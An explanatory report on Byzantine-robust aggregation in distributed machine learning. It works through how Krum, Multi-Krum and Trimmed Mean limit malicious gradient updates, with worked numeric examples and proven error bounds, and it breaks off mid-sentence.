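# Krum and Trimmed Mean: how two Byzantine-robust aggregation rules work and when they fail

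## Why a server cannot simply average the updates it receives

In distributed machine learning, many computers train one model at once. Each computer proposes a change to the model, and a central server combines the proposals, usually by averaging them. Averaging works well as long as every computer is honest and working properly, but a single faulty or malicious computer can ruin the result. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing the average with Krum, an aggregation rule that selects one proposal that lies close to many others. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed another replacement, Trimmed Mean, which discards the extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest.

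### One round of training

For the purposes of aggregation, a model is a list of d numbers, its parameters. Training changes these numbers little by little so as to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on the training data. The work proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the participants, the computers that take part in training.
2. Each participant runs the model on its own data and computes an update, which is also a list of d numbers. The update may be a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, or the change in the parameters after several steps of local training.
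3. The server puts all the updates through an aggregation rule, a function that turns them into one.
4. The server changes the model accordingly and starts the next round.

When the updates are gradients, step 4 is a subtraction. If V₁ to Vₙ are the updates of n participants, F is the aggregation rule and γ is a small positive step size, then

new parameters = old parameters − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ).

A model trained on mobile phones typically needs between 500 and 10,000 such rounds, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

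The same loop runs in very different places. In a data centre, one operator owns all the machines and can deal out a common dataset among them at will. In federated learning the data stay with their owners, who send only updates. The owners may be a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, or a great many personal devices. The survey gives these typical figures:

| | Data centre | Federated, organisations | Federated, devices |
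|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion, with 50 to 5,000 in any one round |
| Data | shared; any machine can read any part | stay with each organisation | stay on each device |
| Can the server address a participant individually? | yes | yes | no |

A data-centre operator can shuffle the dataset so that every machine draws from the same distribution, or give two machines the same data and compare their answers. A federated server can do neither, because the data stay with the participants. These data are heterogeneous, meaning that their distribution differs from one participant to another. Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens. People write the same word with different slant and stroke width. Almost all photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or zoos. Parked cars are covered in snow only in some regions, and some people produce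 far more data than others.

Honest participants with different data send different updates. A common way to limit this difference is to assume a constant G such that, at every setting of the parameters, the squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient is at most G² when averaged over the honest participants. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses a looser condition because a fixed bound fails even for ordinary least-squares regression. It adds B² times the squared length of the average honest gradient to the limit of G², where B is a second constant, so the permitted spread grows with the gradient.

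Honest updates also differ because participants usually compute a gradient on a small random sample of their data, so even two machines with identical datasets would send slightly different vectors. A larger sample reduces this noise but not the differences caused by heterogeneity.

### Byzantine participants

A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything. The name comes from a 1982 article by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the conference version of the Krum paper, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) list software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets as causes of Byzantine behavior, along with deliberate attack. Yin and colleagues add crashes and faulty hardware.

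In the rest of this report, n is the number of participants in a round, and f is the number of Byzantine participants that the operator sets the rule to tolerate. The true number of Byzantine participants may differ from f, and if it is larger, the guarantees no longer hold.

The standard model, as Blanchard and colleagues describe it, assumes that Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule, know what every other participant has sent in the current round, and can coordinate. The server is honest and works to a fixed schedule. If a participant sends nothing, the server counts a vector of zeros as its update, so an attacker cannot opt out of a round by staying silent.

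Real attackers are often weaker than the worst case. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker with one phone among hundreds of millions may take part in at most one round, and may have seen only an outdated copy of the model. The reason to assume the worst is that the guarantee then covers milder cases, including accidental faults such as a broken memory chip.

Malicious participants were long a somewhat hypothetical problem for large models, because those models were trained inside data centres. Failures are frequent there but tend to be easy to notice. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of GPU or memory faults, and each time the operator could restart from a saved copy. Large models are now also trained by groups of strangers, which makes malicious participants a more practical concern. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues,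 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet by participants who could join without anyone's permission. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model with 8.6 billion parameters, trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

### How one participant can dictate the average

Suppose that the server computes a weighted average, λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, in which no weight is zero. The plain average is the case where every weight equals 1/n. Let participant n be Byzantine, and let U be whatever result it wants. It sends

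Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

When the server multiplies the attacker's vector by λₙ and adds the other weighted updates, those updates cancel and leave U. This proves Lemma 1 in Blanchard and colleagues for any number of participants and parameters. With a thousand honest participants, the attacker only has to send a larger vector. Changing the weights does not help unless the server gives the attacker a weight of exactly zero, which requires knowing who the attacker is.

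The attacker needs to know the other updates to make the average exactly U. Without that knowledge, it can still ruin the model by sending a very large vector, but it has less control over the result.

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Take a model with one parameter (d = 1) and seven participants (n = 7). Five are honest and send gradients of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, which differ because their data differ. Their average is 1.14. The other two are malicious, and each sends −4. The plain average of all seven is

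(0.7 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3 + 1.6 − 4 − 4) / 7 = −2.3 / 7 ≈ −0.33.

The attackers have flipped the sign of the average. With a step size of 0.1, the server raises the parameter by 0.033 when it should lower it by 0.114, so the loss on the honest participants' data increases. The two attackers could instead stop the model from changing by each sending −2.85, which makes the average exactly zero.

The server should discard extreme values, and limiting the size of each update does cap the damage. But an attacker who knows the limit can stay under it. Yin and colleagues observe that Byzantine values of moderate size are hard to detect and can still reduce accuracy considerably, even when few machines send them.

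The server therefore needs a rule whose output lands near 1.14 whatever the two attackers send. Ruan and colleagues likewise define the target as the average of the honest participants alone, excluding any data the Byzantine participants may have. The server only has to keep the attackers from moving the result very far, and it does not need to identify them to do so.

### Why honest participants must be in the majority

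No rule can guarantee a result close to the honest participants' best value if at least half the participants are Byzantine and the rule has only the updates to go on. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, give a short proof with two participants, one of them Byzantine. Suppose a rule guarantees a parameter within 1 of the honest participant's best value. One participant behaves as if its best value were 1, the other as if its best value were −4, and both follow the procedure correctly. If the first is honest, the result must lie between 0 and 2. If the second is honest, it must lie between −5 and −3. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so a deterministic rule returns the same answer, but no number lies in both intervals. Loosening the guarantee does not help, because the Byzantine participant can always pretend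 that its best value is farther away. The same argument applies to two groups of fifty.

The proof applies to deterministic rules, including Krum and Trimmed Mean, and makes no assumption about the attackers' skill. The attackers succeed by imitating honest participants who have different data, and the server cannot tell the two apart.

An honest majority removes the contradiction, though some error remains. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this error with a rule's robustness coefficient, κ*. This is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates, in the worst case over all possible sets of updates. No rule can have a coefficient lower than f/(n − 2f).

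To see why, suppose that f = 2 and that five of seven participants send 0 while the other two send 1. If the five are honest, their updates have zero variance, so the rule must return exactly 0 or its coefficient is infinite. But two of the zeros could instead be the malicious updates. The honest values would then be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The output of 0 would have a squared error of 0.16, which is two thirds of the variance and matches the bound f/(n − 2f) = 2/3. With f = 3 the bound rises to 3, and at f = n/2 the formula divides by zero.

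Honest participants must be a majority of those whose updates the rule actually combines. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that when a federated system draws a new sample of participants each round, attackers can be a minority of the whole population but a majority of one round's sample. In that round, no rule that uses only the sample's updates can reliably tell honest participants from attackers.

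The one real exception to the majority requirement is a server that has information besides the updates. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026), the server keeps trusted data of its own and computes a reference gradient from them. It scores each update by how well it agrees with the reference, minus a penalty for size, then weights updates by their scores and ignores any whose score is not positive. The convergence theorem requires only one honest participant, although the bound gets worse as the honest share shrinks. The theorem also requires the server's data to resemble the honest participants' data closely enough, and leaves an error that grows with the mismatch. Ruan and colleagues set such methods aside because a clean dataset is often unavailable in practice. They call a server without one "blind", and Krum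 and Trimmed Mean are designed for blind servers.

### Plausibility, number and identity

For a server that receives seven updates, detecting attackers involves three separate questions: whether a given update is plausible, how many of the senders are malicious, and who each sender is.

Krum and Trimmed Mean only compare the submitted numbers with one another, so they can test whether an update is plausible but not whether its sender is honest. In the running example, a comparison can detect −4 because it is far from the five honest values. But an honest hospital with unusual patients may send the strangest update of the round, and an attacker who sends 0.7 looks the same as the honest participant who sent 0.7.

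The operator must supply the number of Byzantine participants, and in practice has to guess it. Krum takes the number as a setting, f, while Trimmed Mean takes a trimming fraction, β, which is the share of values to remove at each end. Neither rule works out the number from the updates, because a Byzantine participant can follow the procedure exactly on invented data. *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024) concludes that the true number cannot in general be determined, and treats its own setting as the most that the system can tolerate. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) instead assumes that the server knows the number.

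Krum and Trimmed Mean take only a set of vectors as input, so neither rule can determine who sent them. That requires an identity check, a test that a participant must pass before the server considers its update. Because this check does not examine the update's content, it cannot stop an insider, meaning a participant that passes the check and then sends malicious updates.

The two open training runs of 2026 use different checks. In Covenant-72B, a validator applies submitted updates to the model, measures whether the loss falls on small batches of data, and selects the round's contributors partly on that score. The system then scales the chosen updates against their median size and takes a plain average. This is a plausibility test, but it uses data, so the server has some evidence of how an update affects the model. In Agora, a gatekeeper called the Authorizer verifies a newcomer's software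 package before letting the newcomer join. This is closer to an identity check, although it verifies the software rather than the person running it.

The distinction matters most when one adversary can join as many participants. If the attacker who sent the two values of −4 registers four more false participants, known as Sybil identities, there are six malicious updates and five honest ones, so the server no longer has the honest majority that both rules require.

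## How Krum chooses one update and what is proved about it

Krum is designed for settings where most updates are honest. It picks the update that lies closest to its own nearest neighbours. Picking the update closest to all the others would work against a single attacker but fail against two who cooperate.

### Why closeness to every other update is not enough

Suppose that the server adds up the squared distances from each update to all the others and picks the update with the smallest total. For any vector x,

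‖x − V₁‖² + … + ‖x − Vₙ‖² = n · ‖x − V̄‖² + C,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, V̄ is the plain average of the n updates, and C does not depend on x. The server therefore picks the update nearest to the plain average, which attackers can move wherever they like.

A lone attacker gains little from this. The average moves only 1/n as far as the attacker's vector does, so a vector sent far away ends up farther from the average than the honest updates are. Blanchard and colleagues point out that two attackers can cooperate. One sends a remote vector that drags the average away from the honest updates, and the other sends a vector equal to the resulting average.

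In the running example, the two values of −4 put the average of all seven updates at −0.33. The nearest update is 0.7, so the server picks an honest one. But if one attacker sends −29.7 while the other stays at −4, the seven values add up to −28 and their average is exactly −4, so the server picks the attacker's update of −4.

The server could instead examine every possible group of n − f updates and keep the tightest one, meaning the group whose two most distant members are closest together. Blanchard and colleagues rejected this because the number of groups grows exponentially, from 4,845 when n = 20 and f = 4 to about 17 trillion when n = 100 and f = 10. Averaging the tightest group would still be accurate. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues measured a rule's worst-case error relative to the largest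 distance between two honest updates. By that measure, this average comes within a factor of two of the best that any deterministic rule can do.

### The algorithm

Krum keeps the sum of squared distances but leaves the most distant updates out of it. The server does the following in each round:

1. It computes the squared distance between every two updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. This sum is the update's Krum score.
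3. It outputs the update with the lowest score. If several updates tie, it takes the one from the participant with the smallest identifier.

Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

With seven participants and f = 2, each score counts three neighbours. The running example gives these scores:

| Update | Three nearest updates | Krum score |
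|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.7, 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.3, 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.70 |
| −4 (each) | −4, 0.7, 1.0 | 0 + 22.09 + 25 = 47.09 |

Krum outputs 1.0, which is close to the honest average of 1.14. Sending −29.7 no longer works. No honest update has an attacker among its three nearest neighbours, so the honest scores stay the same, while the remaining −4 no longer has another attacker's update nearby and its score rises to 73.1.

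An honest participant can rely on n − f − 1 others being honest, and Krum subtracts one more as a safety margin to get n − f − 2, as *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) explains. Each score therefore leaves out the f + 1 most distant updates. At most f of those can be malicious, so at least one is honest. Every neighbour counted in an honest update's score, even a malicious one, is therefore at least as close to it as that omitted honest update. For the update 1.0, the three omitted updates are the two values of −4 and the honest 1.6.

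Krum also requires n > 2f + 2. Under this condition, each score counts more than f neighbours, so the neighbours counted for a malicious update cannot all be malicious. If seven participants included three attackers and the operator set f = 3, each score would count only two neighbours. The attackers could then all send −4, each of their updates would have a score of zero, and Krum would output −4.

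The condition allows at most 8 Byzantine participants out of 20. Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed a variant, Krum*, that leaves out f updates from each score instead of f + 1. This raises the limit to 9 out of 20, and in general allows any f < n/2.

Krum takes O(n²(d + log n)) operations, meaning at most a constant times n²(d + log n). Computing the n² distances takes about d operations each, and sorting the n lists of distances takes about n² log n. In a large model d is far bigger than log n, so Krum takes roughly n times as many operations as averaging, which needs about nd. Blanchard and colleagues compare Krum with an earlier method for agreeing on vectors, which is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters because its number of operations grows as nᵈ.

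### What (α, f)-Byzantine resilience requires

An aggregation rule is useful if the model keeps improving despite the attackers. Blanchard and colleagues turned this into a formal property. They assume that honest updates are independent random vectors from a single distribution whose mean is the true gradient g. This assumption implies that honest participants all have the same kind of data and that their updates differ only through sampling noise. The f malicious vectors may depend on the honest ones in any way.

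Let G be a random honest update, let E denote an average over the random samples, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the inner product of two vectors, which is positive when they point less than 90° apart. For an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, a rule with output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions:

1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the form E‖G‖^r₁ · … · E‖G‖^rₙ₋₁, where the exponents add up to r.

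The first condition means that the server's average step reduces the loss. It holds whenever E F lies within a distance R < ‖g‖ of the true gradient g, with sin α = R/‖g‖. The second condition limits how large the output can be. Without it, attackers could leave the average direction intact and still push the model far off course with occasional huge steps.

### How honest distances limit a malicious winner

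*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* describes Krum as ensuring that the chosen gradient comes from a correctly behaving participant. The theorem promises less. A malicious update can win, and most of the proof by Blanchard and colleagues deals with that case. They show that a malicious winner must be close to honest updates:

1. The winner has the lowest score, so its score is no higher than that of any honest update.
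2. An honest update's score may include distances to malicious neighbours. But some omitted honest update is at least as far away as each of those neighbours, so the distance to that honest update can replace the malicious distances in an upper bound.
3. At least n − 2f − 2 of the winner's own neighbours are honest. Dividing the bound on its score by n − 2f − 2 therefore limits its average squared distance to them.

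The final bound contains only distances between honest updates. If the noise in one honest update has an expected squared length of dσ², then the expected squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ², which an attacker cannot increase. Blanchard and colleagues compare the argument to the median of a list of numbers, which lies between two honest values if most of the values are honest.

Attackers still have some influence over the result. Suppose that both attackers in the running example send 1.6 instead of −4. Three participants now share that value, and each has a score of 0 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Krum outputs 1.6, which is at the edge of the honest range and 0.46 above the honest average. The attackers would gain nothing by sending 1,000 instead.

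### How small the noise has to be

The proof shows that Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if n > 2f + 2 and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where √d · σ is the typical length of the noise in an honest update and

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

The angle α then satisfies sin α = η(n, f) · √d · σ / ‖g‖.

For 20 participants and f = 4, the formula gives

η(20, 4) = √( 2 · (16 + (56 + 240)/10) ) = √91.2 ≈ 9.5.

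The noise in an honest update must therefore be shorter than about a tenth of the true gradient. Computing each gradient from a batch of b examples divides the noise's typical length by √b. If the noise from a single example is as long as the gradient, each participant needs a batch of at least 92 examples. Once the gradient shrinks to a tenth of that length, the batch must exceed 9,000 examples.

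Adding participants does not help if the share of attackers stays the same. With n = 100 and f = 20, η rises to about 36, so the noise must be below 3% of the gradient's length. Plain averaging improves with more participants when everyone is honest, because the noise in the average shrinks.

Part of this strictness comes from the proof rather than from Krum. Even with f = 0 and no attackers, η(20, 0) is about 6.3. Krum's choice depends on the random updates, which the proof handles crudely by adding up the possible errors of all the candidates. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, η(7, 2) is about 7.3 and the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.30. Even if all of that spread were sampling noise, their product, about 2.2, would be well above the gradient of 1.14, so the theorem would give no guarantee. Krum still made a good choice against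 the two values of −4. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor than η would suffice.

### Why the guarantee runs out near a minimum

The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, but the sampling noise usually is not, so the condition on the noise must fail at some point as training approaches a minimum.

The convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues assumes that the condition holds at every setting of the parameters, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that the loss is "convex enough" far from the origin. It concludes that the gradient tends to zero with probability one. Blanchard and colleagues interpret this more modestly, as showing that the model reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η(n, f) · √d · σ. Inside that region, attackers can use the noise to hide their updates and bias Krum's choice.

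Farhadkhani and colleagues call the underlying assumption "vanishing variance" and object that real training often violates it. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues found a setting in which no aggregation rule can satisfy it, described in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). In that setting, participants protect their data by adding random noise to each gradient before sending it, which can provide a formal guarantee called differential privacy. The noise does not shrink with the gradient, so near a minimum it is always too large to meet the assumption.

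Guerraoui and colleagues therefore require the condition only where the gradient is longer than some threshold. The theorem then guarantees only that training brings the gradient's length down to about that threshold. In a note at the top of their paper, they call (α, f)-Byzantine resilience "restrictive" and refer readers to a later analysis with a more general definition.

Participants can get around the problem by sending a running average of their own gradients, known as momentum. For example, a participant might send 99% of its previous vector plus 1% of its new gradient. If the noise is independent from round to round, this averaging eventually cuts the noise's typical length to about 7% of the original. However, the averaged vector lags behind the current gradient.

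Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that honest momentum vectors draw closer together as training proceeds, which limits what attackers can do. With Krum* and any f < n/2, the expected squared gradient can become arbitrarily small given enough rounds, as long as the noise stays below a fixed limit. The theorem assumes that all honest participants draw from the same data distribution. In experiments on three image datasets with four attacks, combining momentum with a robust rule worked best, and either one alone did poorly against some of the attacks.

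### The 2017 experiments

The first version of the Krum paper was purely theoretical. The conference version describes Krum as arguably the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent, and it adds experiments on two small datasets, MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and spambase (4,601 entries for spam filtering). The model for MNIST was a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, and honest participants computed each gradient from only three examples.

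Without attackers, Krum learned far more slowly than averaging. This is unsurprising, since Krum updated the model using a single gradient computed from three examples, while averaging combined the gradients of all participants. Krum showed a clear advantage only when about a third of the participants were Byzantine.

Another experiment measured how much error resilience adds by comparing errors at round 500. One reviewer objected that this was too early to judge the final model. Even with 100 examples per batch, 500 rounds cover only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. The same reviewer asked why the test of Multi-Krum used only one setting, m = n − f, which assumes the operator knows the number of attackers.

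A third reviewer voted against the paper because Krum did so badly without an attack. The reviewer thought an operator would accept such a loss of accuracy only if they were certain that at least 33% of the machines would misbehave. The experiments showed that Krum could withstand attacks that ruin averaging, but only on problems small enough for a single computer.

### Multi-Krum

Krum keeps only one update, so it loses most of the benefit of having many participants. If 16 honest participants send independent noisy gradients, their average has a quarter of the noise of any single gradient. Multi-Krum recovers part of this benefit by averaging the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, and Krum is the special case m = 1.

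Blanchard and colleagues first analysed a slower variant that runs Krum, removes the update it selects, and repeats until it has m updates. They mentioned the faster method of taking the m updates with the lowest scores at once, but left its resilience an open question.

In the running example with m = 5, Multi-Krum selects the five honest updates and outputs their average, 1.14. If both attackers instead send 1.6, it selects the three copies of 1.6 along with 1.0 and 1.1, and outputs 1.38. The error is 0.24, compared with 0.46 for Krum, because averaging with honest updates dilutes the attackers' effect.

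Two 2019 papers, *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues) and *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui), answered the open question using (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Both state that Multi-Krum is resilient if n ≥ 2f + 3 and m ≤ n − f − 2. The idea is that each selected update points, on average, into a cone around the true gradient. This cone is convex, so the average of vectors inside it is also inside it.

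The written proof is weak where it assumes that the worst-scoring of the m selected updates scores no higher than any honest update. This is true of Krum's single winner, but the update in m-th place is only guaranteed to score no higher than the updates that Multi-Krum leaves out. Farhadkhani and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a selected malicious update with an unselected honest one, which always exists when m ≤ n − f.

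The two 2019 papers also estimate how fast Multi-Krum learns, relative to averaging, when nobody attacks. Damaskinos and colleagues put the ratio on the order of √(m/n), while El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui put it on the order of m/n. With 20 participants and m = 14, these expressions equal 0.84 and 0.70. In both estimates, learning is faster with a larger m. A larger f lowers the highest m that the theorem allows. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe f as a contract between the rule's designer and its user. For example, they suggest setting f to 1% of n if 1% of a data centre's machines fail each day.

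Damaskinos and colleagues built Multi-Krum into the machine-learning framework TensorFlow and measured a 19% overhead over ordinary TensorFlow when there was no attack. Their implementation also accepts updates that contain infinite values or entries that are not numbers, which an attacker can send to break a naive distance calculation.

### The robustness coefficient

(α, f)-Byzantine resilience does not give each rule a single number for comparing it with other rules, and it assumes that honest data are all alike. Allouah and colleagues introduced a criterion without that assumption. They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if its squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, whatever the updates are. But a rule that satisfies this for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so the criterion alone does not assign the rule a single value.

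The smallest κ that works is the robustness coefficient κ* introduced earlier. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define it formally:

κ*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / ( (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² ).

Here S is a set of n − f updates, x̄_S is their average, and the sum runs over the members of S. The supremum, or least upper bound, covers every list of n vectors and every choice of S, because the server does not know which updates are honest. The definition excludes the case where all the updates in S are identical.

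In the running example, the honest variance is about 0.09. When the attackers send −4, Krum's squared error is 0.14² ≈ 0.02, which is 0.22 times the honest variance. When they send 1.6, the squared error is 2.3 times the honest variance.

The coefficient matters because it limits how far training can go. Allouah and colleagues proved that if participants send exact gradients, T rounds of training can produce a model whose squared gradient is at most

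4κG² + 4L · (initial loss − lowest possible loss) / T,

where G² is the limit on how much honest gradients differ and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. The second term disappears over many rounds, but 4κG² remains. Unlike the 2017 theorem, this result does not require honest updates to become more alike as the gradient shrinks.

Bareilles and colleagues could not compute κ* exactly for Krum or Multi-Krum, but they proved upper and lower bounds. These are the values for n = 20 and f = 4:

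| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 16 | 1.33 | 4.43 |

Krum's upper bound is (1 + √2)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), slightly better than the value of 8 that follows from the earlier analysis by Allouah and colleagues. The proof resembles the 2017 argument but uses no probability. If each score is divided by n − f, the average score of the selected updates is at most twice the honest variance. Any update with a low score must be close to the honest average, because at least n − 2f of the n − f points in its neighbourhood are honest.

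Krum's lower bound comes from a case in which the updates form two clusters of nearly equal size, and Multi-Krum's comes from a case with three clusters. Suppose 4 participants send −1, 12 send 0, and 4 send a value just below 1. With m = 16, Multi-Krum selects the zeros and the values near 1, and outputs about 0.25. If the participants who sent −1 or 0 are the honest ones, the true average is −0.25. The squared error is then 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, which gives a ratio of 1.33.

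The ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust. Multi-Krum does have a smaller guaranteed worst-case error, but only when m is fairly large. With 20 participants and f = 4, the upper bound stays at 7.77 until m reaches 10, then starts to fall. Bareilles and colleagues also cite several experimental comparisons in which Multi-Krum outperformed Krum in robustness and speed.

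Krum also has a weakness when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 participants, its κ* is at least 0.98, while the lower bound for any rule is only about 0.01. For Multi-Krum with m = 99, κ* is between 0.04 and 1.33, a range too wide to show how much it improves on Krum in this case.

These bounds apply to a slightly different rule from the 2017 version. Bareilles and colleagues score each update using its n − f nearest points, including itself, so they count n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than in the original. The extra neighbour can change which update Krum selects, although they present the two definitions as equivalent. In the running example, with four neighbours, 1.1 scores 0.46 and 1.0 scores 0.55, so Krum outputs 1.1 instead of 1.0.

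Bareilles and colleagues also present their work as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The two 2019 papers, which El-Mhamdi also co-wrote, had already claimed a proof, but for a different notion of resilience. That notion concerns the average direction of the output, assumes that honest participants have identically distributed data, and requires small noise. Resilience in this sense does not imply that κ* is finite.

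The 2022 result is harder to set aside. Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed Multi-Krum with n − f − 1 neighbours, which is the same rule that Bareilles and colleagues use. They proved that for any set of updates, the error is at most λ times the largest distance between two honest updates, where

λ = (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · min{1, (n − m)/(n − f)}.

The square of that largest distance is at most 2(n − f) times the honest variance. It follows that κ* is at most 2(n − f)λ², so the 2022 proof already implied a finite robustness coefficient. For n = 20, f = 4 and m = 16, this bound is about 9.3, compared with 4.43 from Bareilles and colleagues. If f and m remain fixed shares of n, the older bound grows in proportion to n, while the newer one stays below a fixed limit.

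## How Trimmed Mean works and what is proved about it

Trimmed Mean works on one parameter at a time, so it can discard one number from a participant's update and keep the next, whereas Krum and Multi-Krum keep or reject each update as a whole. Trimmed Mean takes fewer operations than Krum and has a smaller worst-case error relative to the spread of the honest updates. However, its trimming fraction must be at least as large as the share of malicious participants.

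### Trimming one parameter at a time

The operator chooses a trimming fraction β below 1/2. The server multiplies it by n and rounds down to get k, the number of values to drop at each end. In each round, the server does the following for every parameter:

1. It sorts the n values that the participants sent for that parameter.
2. It drops the k smallest and the k largest values.
3. It averages the n − 2k values that remain.

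If x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ are the sorted values, the result is

(x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (n − 2k).

The d results form the output vector. Sorting takes about n log n operations per parameter, so Trimmed Mean needs only slightly more computation than averaging, whereas Krum needs about n times as much as averaging.

In the running example, the sorted values are −4, −4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. With k = 2, the server drops the two values of −4 along with 1.3 and 1.6, and outputs

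(0.7 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 ≈ 0.93.

Trimming removes both malicious values, but the result is still 0.21 below the honest average of 1.14. Malicious values could be at either end, so the server trims both ends, which also removes the two highest honest values.

Unlike Krum, which always outputs a vector that some participant sent, Trimmed Mean usually outputs one that nobody sent. Suppose three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and k = 1. The values for each parameter are 0, 0 and 1, so the server drops the 1 and one of the 0s, keeps the other 0, and outputs (0, 0, 0). This is not even a weighted average of the three updates, because the entries of any weighted average would add up to 1. The model stays the same in that round, although every participant proposed a change.

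### Why surviving malicious values lie within the honest range

Trimming can leave some malicious values in place, but if at most k of the values for a parameter are malicious, any that survive lie between two honest values. Suppose a malicious value survives. The server has dropped k values that are at least as large. These cannot all be malicious, because together with the survivor they would make k + 1 malicious values, so some honest value is at least as large as the survivor. By the same argument, some honest value is at least as small.

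Trimmed Mean can discard every honest value. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with two honest participants, one attacker and k = 1. If the attacker sends a number between the two honest values, the server drops both honest values and outputs the attacker's number. The attacker can move the output anywhere between the honest values but not outside them, so the output differs from their average by at most half the gap between them.

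The proof counts malicious values separately for each parameter, so it also covers faults where the corrupt values for different parameters come from different participants. *Phocas* (2018) analyses Trimmed Mean under this broader assumption, which limits only the number of corrupt values per parameter. With seven participants and k = 2, every participant could send some corrupt values, as long as no parameter received more than two. Krum's guarantee does not cover this case because it requires n − f updates that are honest in every parameter.

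If the operator sets k too low, the protection disappears. With k = 1 in the running example, one of the two −4s remains after trimming and the output falls to 0.02. If both attackers send −1,000 instead, the output is about −199. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use Trimmed Mean to prove that a rule robust to a given number of attackers can have unlimited error when there are more.

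### How far the output can be from the honest average

Lowering one of the values never raises the output of Trimmed Mean. The two attackers in the running example therefore do the most damage by sending either two very low values or two very high ones. Low values give 0.93, as before. High values leave 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 after trimming, which average 1.33. The output always lies between 0.93 and 1.33, whereas the same attackers could move Krum's output to 1.6.

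In general, if f participants are malicious and k = f, the output for each parameter lies between two averages: that of the n − 2f lowest honest values and that of the n − 2f highest. This leads to error bounds that hold for every set of updates, without any assumption about probability. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, proved that

squared error ≤ 2f(n − f) / (n − 2f)² · ζ²,

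where ζ is the distance from the honest average to the honest update farthest from it. For n = 20 and f = 4, the factor is 128/144 ≈ 0.89. The output is then closer to the honest average than ζ. With f = 8 the factor rises to 12, so the guarantee allows an error of about 3.5 times ζ.

The robustness coefficient κ* uses the honest variance instead of the largest deviation. Allouah and colleagues proved that for Trimmed Mean it is at most

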